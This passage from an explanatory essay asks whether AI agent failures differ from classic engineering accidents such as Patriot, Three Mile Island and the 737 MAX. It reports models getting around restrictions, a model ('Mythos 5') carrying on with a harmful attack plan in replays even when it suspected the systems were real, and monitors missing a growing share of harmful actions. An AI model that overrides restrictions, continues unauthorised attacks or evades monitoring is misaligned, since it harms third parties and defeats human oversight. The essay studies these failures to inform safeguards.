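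Finally, developers can test an AI agent thousands of times, which would be impractical with aircraft crash tests. If 3,000 independent runs produce no failures, the true failure rate is probably below about one in 1,000. But this estimate applies only to situations like those tested.

### Are these only differences of degree?

A sceptic could reply that none of the five assumptions was ever quite true. Patriot's computer encountered an aircraft that didn't fit its designers' categories. The valve light at Three Mile Island misled the operators. Organisations have always had to supervise workers who might misreport what they did or get round the rules. On this view, agents need more of the old precautions and no new theory.

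A good deal of evidence supports this. Anthropic believes the security incidents would not have happened if it had properly cut off the exercises from the internet, an ordinary engineering precaution. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond their task or tried to evade oversight. Jordan Taylor of UK AISI, in a personal note on the institute's expert interviews, called current oversight "pretty decent" because people can usually catch AIs that deliberately do bad things, but expects oversight to get harder. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* reports that Mythos Preview got around restrictions in under 0.01% of its responses, though a company whose agents produce a million responses could still have up to 100 such cases.

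The replays directly test one part of the sceptic's case. If Mythos 5 had simply been misinformed, like the Patriot crew, better information should have changed what it did. Shortly before the model committed to a harmful plan, Anthropic added stronger signs that the system was real. The share of replays in which the model said that it might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time either way. Only an explicit statement that it was dealing with the live internet stopped the original plan every time. Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, became much less likely to continue an attack when clues showed that nobody had authorised it. The sceptic's reading therefore fits Opus 4.7 reasonably well but not Mythos 5, and nobody could have identified this difference from the damage alone.

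A lower failure rate doesn't always mean fewer uncaught failures. *AI models are becoming unknowable* (Mills, 2026) suggests that models may be getting safer while getting harder to monitor. If harmful actions fell from 8 to 3 in 10,000 while the share that monitors miss rose from 10% to 40%, uncaught harmful actions would rise from 0.8 to 1.2 in 10,000.

The comparison with human staff is helpful but incomplete. A bank requires two signatures on a large payment because two employees are unlikely to make the same mistake or agree to the same fraud. Two copies of one model may well make the same mistake, just as every 737 MAX had the same fault in MCAS. An agent may also try a different approach when it is stopped, as a determined employee might but MCAS did not, and unlike an employee, it can work in a thousand offices at once. A company that uses agents has to plan for both problems, so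 the second approval should come from a person or system that uses different evidence and that the agent can't influence.
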